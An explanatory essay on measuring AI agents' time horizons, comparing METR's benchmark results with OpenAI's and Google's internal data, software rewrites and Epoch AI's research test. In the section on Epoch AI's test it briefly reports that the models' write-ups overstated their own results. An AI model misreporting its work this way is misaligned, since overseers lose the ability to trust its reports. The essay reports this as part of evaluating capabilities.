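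METR also says on its page of estimates that measuring horizons at higher reliability would require very short tasks, which are harder to design and time, and that a few broken tasks would heavily affect the result. It expects these horizons to grow at a similar rate to the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two have grown at similar rates. That is plausible, but METR derives both from the same fitted curve, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if it had measured them separately.

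In one of its alternative fits, METR capped the success rate at 99.5% because research suggests that people fail even trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* replaces the fixed success level with a human baseline, defining a model's horizon as the longest task on which the model is more reliable than METR's human participants. It finds that this horizon doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period.

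The idea is sensible, but METR's data aren't well suited to it, because participants had an incentive to give up early, which makes people look less reliable than they are. The new horizon is also the point where two gently sloping curves cross, so a small change in either curve can move it a long way.

An average success rate also doesn't show whether a model fails the same tasks every time or different ones. Suppose a model answers 97% of a set of questions correctly on a single try. An evaluator could test for this difference by asking each question ten times and counting only those the model gets right every time.

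Suppose a question counts as correct only if the model answers it correctly on all ten tries. The model scores 97% if it always fails the same 3% of questions, but only about 74% if it has an independent 3% chance of failing any question on each try.

Whether a model solves a task reliably or only some of the time matters more on long tasks, where each attempt costs more. Opus 4.6 solved four of METR's longest software tasks reliably and ten only some of the time. Someone who can't check the results could safely give it only the first four.

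## Judging whether a score predicts real long work

A model that solves a test task every time may still do badly at a similar job, because the test leaves out much of what makes the job hard. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people who share METR's chart often imply or say that models may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR doesn't claim this, and states on its estimates page that even an eight-hour time horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs. It adds that horizons probably range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

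### How test tasks differ from jobs

Suppose the task is to speed up a slow program. In a test, the instructions name the program, the necessary files are on the machine, and a script measures the running time. An employee given the same task might first have to find out which program is slow, why a colleague wrote it that way, and whether another team relies on the part that needs to change.

Test tasks differ from jobs in at least five ways:

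- The goal is clear. A job often begins with a vague request, and working out what would count as success is part of the work.
- A program checks the result. In many jobs, the only check is another person's opinion, which may come weeks later.
- The solver needs little prior context. An employee draws on old conversations, unwritten habits and knowledge of the existing code.
- There are no colleagues to consult, persuade or wait for.
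- Mistakes are cheap. An agent that wrecks a test environment fails one run, while an agent that wrecks a company's database causes damage that may be impossible to undo.

Most of these differences make jobs harder than tests, but some make jobs easier. An agent at work can ask what a request means, and a colleague may catch its mistakes early.

### Messier tasks and human reviewers

METR tried to measure the effect of such differences in its original time horizon study. It rated its longer tasks on 16 features that tend to make real work messy, such as irreversible mistakes, limited resources, a changing environment and no way to check one's work. The average task had 3.2 of these features, and no task had more than eight. METR estimates that writing a good research paper would have between nine and 15.

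Models did worse on messier tasks than the length of the tasks would predict. Each additional feature of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. This slope can't hold all the way to real research, because nine more features would lower success by over 70 points, which is more than most models' total success rate. The study therefore shows the direction of the effect but can't predict its size in jobs much messier than the test. Models improved at about the same rate on the messier tasks as on the cleaner ones, which suggests that messiness delays progress but doesn't stop it.

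A follow-up study in 2025 compared automatic scoring with human review. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. Its code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, but none of the passing solutions was ready to use. They typically lacked tests or documentation, or had poor code quality. METR estimated that a developer would need 20 to 30 minutes to fix one, about a third of the time the whole task would take by hand.

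The same work thus scores 38% under one rule and zero under the other. Neither number describes its value well, since a solution that cuts a developer's time by two-thirds is useful even if it fails the review. Only about seven solutions passed the tests, so the true share of passing solutions that are ready to use could be as high as a third. Later models write better code, but their solutions can still pass the tests without being ready to use, because tests check only what somebody thought to test.

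### METR's judgment tasks

For its November 2026 update, METR added tasks that have no automatic check. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations for METR's own research, and METR's staff scored the proposals. Newsroom America reports that the staff found none of them useful. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar".

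These two results are hard to reconcile unless the bar is lower than actual usefulness. The staff's verdict would also be easier to interpret if there were a score for people to compare it with. Experienced researchers have many ideas that their colleagues reject, and an outsider who knew as little about METR's plans as the models did might also propose nothing that METR wanted.

In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did less well than people. The task probably used the dataset that Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) describe in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, since METR (2026) lists it among the five tasks it used to test Opus 5.5 before release. The dataset contains 951 critiques of short argumentative texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and politics. People with expertise in such arguments rated each critique on several qualities, including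 how central the disputed point is and how successfully the critique attacks it. A model rates the same critiques, and its score depends on how closely its ratings match the human ones.

One of the texts claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. It argues that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, that all her beliefs are true, and that Bertie therefore ought to marry Madeline. A critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three human raters gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, because that premise is only about what somebody believes. The moral claim enters with the second premise, that her beliefs, including her moral ones, are true. Claude Opus 4 accepted the critique and rated its strength at 0.9.

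Rating a short text and critique takes a person about 5 to 15 minutes. By METR's measure, that is well within any leading model's horizon, so the task's length can't explain why models do worse than people. Cooper and colleagues also found that letting models reason before answering didn't usually improve their ratings.

One person, Emery Cooper, provided the human ratings for 946 of the 951 critiques, and many have no other rating, so a model that disagrees with Cooper isn't necessarily wrong. The researchers also warn that a model might score well by learning to recognise a critique's style, because critiques written by models are mostly weak and long ones by the researchers are mostly strong.

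METR has seen similar weaknesses in longer work. In an open-ended research task, Claude Mythos 5 chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. METR (2026) has since used a task called Sunlight, in which an agent conducts open-ended research and writes a report.

There are still too few judgment tasks to establish a trend. According to Faisal, METR acknowledges in its report that this makes it hard to predict how quickly models will improve on them.

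### What OpenAI and Google have published about their own work

AI companies can observe agents on real jobs at a scale no outside evaluator can match. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) announces that the company has an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for a total of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour.

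OpenAI also measured how often the agents succeeded, grouping tasks by the estimated time a person would need. An AI classifier judged each outcome from whatever evidence was available. Success rates generally rose between January and July at several task lengths, but over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text the agents wrote, and people still decided which ideas to pursue.

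OpenAI followed this in November with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which examines where agents' performance remains uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents working on their own completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI says its models do worse on tasks from employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite.

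Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for that model, reports no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research inside the company, though some parts of the work are becoming automated while people remain involved. According to a comparison by the author and investor Ramez Naam, Google's agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks about nine minutes long.

Much less is public about Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on extensive access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Outsiders can read METR's main conclusions about risk but can't check most of the evidence behind them.

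### Naam's 33-fold and 41-fold gaps

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the companies' figures contradict forecasts based on METR's chart. Naam converts each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, into an estimated METR time horizon at 80% success. The estimates are 33 times the horizon in OpenAI's internal work and 41 times the horizon in Google's.

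| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Internal horizon at 80% success | 12–16 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Extrapolated METR horizon for a matching model | 6.6–8.8 hours | 6.2 hours |
| Ratio | 33 | 41 |
| Ratio using the best model of 1 September (26.7 hours) | 133 | 177 |

The 12 minutes for OpenAI come from Naam's ratio of 133, while Faisal gives an adjusted figure of 16. The hours in the second row are the internal horizons multiplied by the ratios. The ratios of 133 and 177 are less informative than the other two because they compare one company's daily work with the strongest model available anywhere.

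Naam's extrapolated horizons are plausible, though METR did not measure them. In its November update, METR puts the leading models' 50% horizon at about a working week. In METR's original results, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, which would make it 7 to 10 hours here. The tenfold difference measured for Claude Opus 4.6 would make it four hours, still 15 to 20 times OpenAI's internal figure. The gap is large either way, but it reflects a difference in what models can do only if the two sets of numbers measure the same thing.

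| | METR's suite | OpenAI's internal tasks, as described in September |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Self-contained and clearly specified | Whatever researchers asked agents to do |
| Human time | Mostly timed in suite 1.1, mostly estimated in the November 2026 suite | Estimated |
| Success | Mostly scored by a program | Judged by an AI classifier, with uncertain cases left out |
| Human help during the task | None | Frequent on long tasks |

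The human times may differ most. Faisal reports that most of the human times in METR's November suite are also estimates. In suite 1.1, METR mostly timed people who were new to a project, and on a handful of its own software issues such people took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the company's code, a task that METR would call two hours long might count as 7 to 24 minutes at OpenAI. Adjusting for this would reduce a 33-fold gap to between twofold and sevenfold. The adjustment is speculative, because OpenAI describes its estimates only as the time "a human" would take, and METR's comparison covered very few issues.

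Impossible tasks are another problem, and one of three objections Naam raises to the comparison. METR tries to remove broken tasks from its suite, but employees sometimes ask for things that can't be done, or abandon a request halfway. This lowers an 80% horizon much more than a 50% horizon. The model from the previous section has a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of 40 minutes. If 15% of its tasks became impossible, it would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Its 80% horizon would drop to less than seven minutes, and its 50% horizon to about two and a half hours. If 20% of its tasks were impossible, it would have no 80% horizon.

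A comparison at 50% success is therefore safer. If OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own, their 50% horizon is probably between two and three hours. METR's figure of a working week is 13 to 20 times as long. This gap is about half of Naam's. It doesn't yet account for differences in how well people know the project, or for errors in the human times, which are mostly estimates on both sides.

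The ratios are also less precise than they look because of where the internal horizons fall. Nguyen and Fithian found that, on METR's tasks, difficulty for models hardly changes between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. If the same is true of office work, a very small change in ability could move an internal horizon from 12 minutes to 30, which would reduce a ratio of 33 to 13.

Other differences may make the gap look smaller than it is. Researchers presumably give agents the work they expect them to do well. OpenAI's classifier leaves out cases with uncertain outcomes, some of which may be failures that nobody noticed. In September's figures, a task could count as successful even if a person had stepped in.

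Naam's other two objections are that the ECI might not be the ideal measure and that Anthropic might simply be far ahead. The rough check from METR's own 50% horizon largely answers the first, since it gives a similar gap without using the ECI. A lead by Anthropic can't explain the result at OpenAI, whose GPT-6 Astra is among the models with a measured horizon of about a week.

Naam also argues that the gap is widening, and Faisal reports that it has roughly tripled since June. METR's horizons double every 3.6 months, so they would grow about 2.2-fold from June to October. If OpenAI's internal horizon had stayed flat, the gap to METR's trend would have grown by the same factor. It could have tripled only if the forecast rose faster than METR's measurements or if internal horizons fell. Horizons might appear to fall, or to grow slowly, because people give agents harder work as the agents improve.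 OpenAI did see researchers delegate higher-level and longer tasks over the year.

The agreement between OpenAI's and Google's results is the best evidence for Naam's view that models are much less reliable on everyday research work than many readers infer from METR's chart. It is weaker evidence that the chart is wrong, since METR doesn't present its horizons as the length of job an employee could hand to a model. The factors of 33 and 41 combine a real difference in difficulty with differences in timing, scoring and task selection, and the published figures aren't enough to separate them.

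### Software rewrites and research problems

Some real projects suggest the opposite. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how one engineer supervised Claude as it ported Bun, a program for running JavaScript, to the programming language Rust. Claude ported about 535,000 lines of code in 11 days. GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), from the newsletter Engineer's Codex, one engineer led most of that work with a team's support. The engineer estimated that the AI cost about $120,000 and that the work would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

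Both projects would take a person far longer than a working week, but neither shows that a model can work alone for that long. People chose each project, watched its progress and decided when the result was good enough. They could not have checked all the code by reading it. The Bun port advanced by nearly 49,000 lines a day, so someone reading for ten hours without a break would have had to read about 80 lines a minute to keep up. Most of the checking had to come from running the code.

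Rewrites suit this kind of checking unusually well because the old program already specifies what the new one should do, and existing tests can show where the two differ. A large program also has many files and functions that agents can translate more or less separately. METR might therefore count much of a rewrite as a batch of shorter tasks, although the parts still have to work together at the end.

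Epoch AI set a very different problem in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), asking two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated these results. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task. They had already been exposed to the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

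Epoch AI found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where automatic checks make reinforcement learning easier, and cautions that other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. But models can still fail when a program can check the result. Models working on a training method could run experiments and see how well each idea worked, yet they failed. OpenAI's agents also failed most of their complex inference coding tasks, although a computer can test code.

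It probably matters more whether the checks give useful feedback during the work. When a translated function gives the wrong output, the failure shows roughly where the mistake is. When a new training method performs badly, the score doesn't show whether the idea was wrong, the implementation had a bug, or the settings needed adjusting, so it's hard to know what to try next. People who design evaluations for METR get even less feedback, because they may not know whether a design is useful until somebody has used it.

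| Project | Target | Checks during the work | Human role | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bun and GitHub rewrites | An existing program | Many, each tied to a part of the code | Supervision throughout | Working software |
| Epoch AI's research test | The gain from an unseen method | An overall measure of performance | Setting the problem | 15% and 2% of the gain |
| METR's evaluation design task | Something METR could use | None that is automatic | Judging the proposals | No proposal useful |

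A middle case is improving something that already works. METR (2026) considered Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, mainly because of its performance on a version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Every attempt yields a time, and a contestant can keep each change that helps. METR still thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, though it was uncertain.

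Engineers supervised the rewrites throughout, while the research tests had no human supervision, so some of the difference in results may come from the engineers rather than the kind of work. A skilled researcher might have steered the models in Epoch's test away from a bad idea after an hour. The rewrites are also successes that their participants chose to publish, and companies rarely write about ports they abandoned.

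METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) measured people and models working together. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a training script run faster, and were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight, which is 1.8 times as fast. This measures how much a better model helps a person who remains in charge. A model could improve greatly on this measure and still be unable to finish the job by itself.

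### Questions to ask before making a claim about autonomy

A reader who sees a long time horizon, or a report of a huge project that an agent completed, can ask:

- Who decided what to do, and how much of the plan did the agent receive at the start?
- What would have revealed a mistake, and would it have done so before more work depended on the mistake?
- Does the stated length refer to a newcomer's time or an experienced employee's, and did anyone measure it?
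- How often did a person intervene, and does the score count those runs as successes?
- Would the person who needed the work have accepted it, or did it only pass a test?
- Could the project be split into short pieces with their own checks?
- Did somebody choose the tasks before seeing the results, and how many similar attempts failed?
- What success rate does the job require, given the cost of a failure that nobody notices?

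The answers to these questions may be reassuring for a supervised port of a well-tested program, even if the model's measured horizon is only a few hours. But most of them remain unanswered for an agent that chooses its own research direction and reports its own results, even if its measured horizon is a week.
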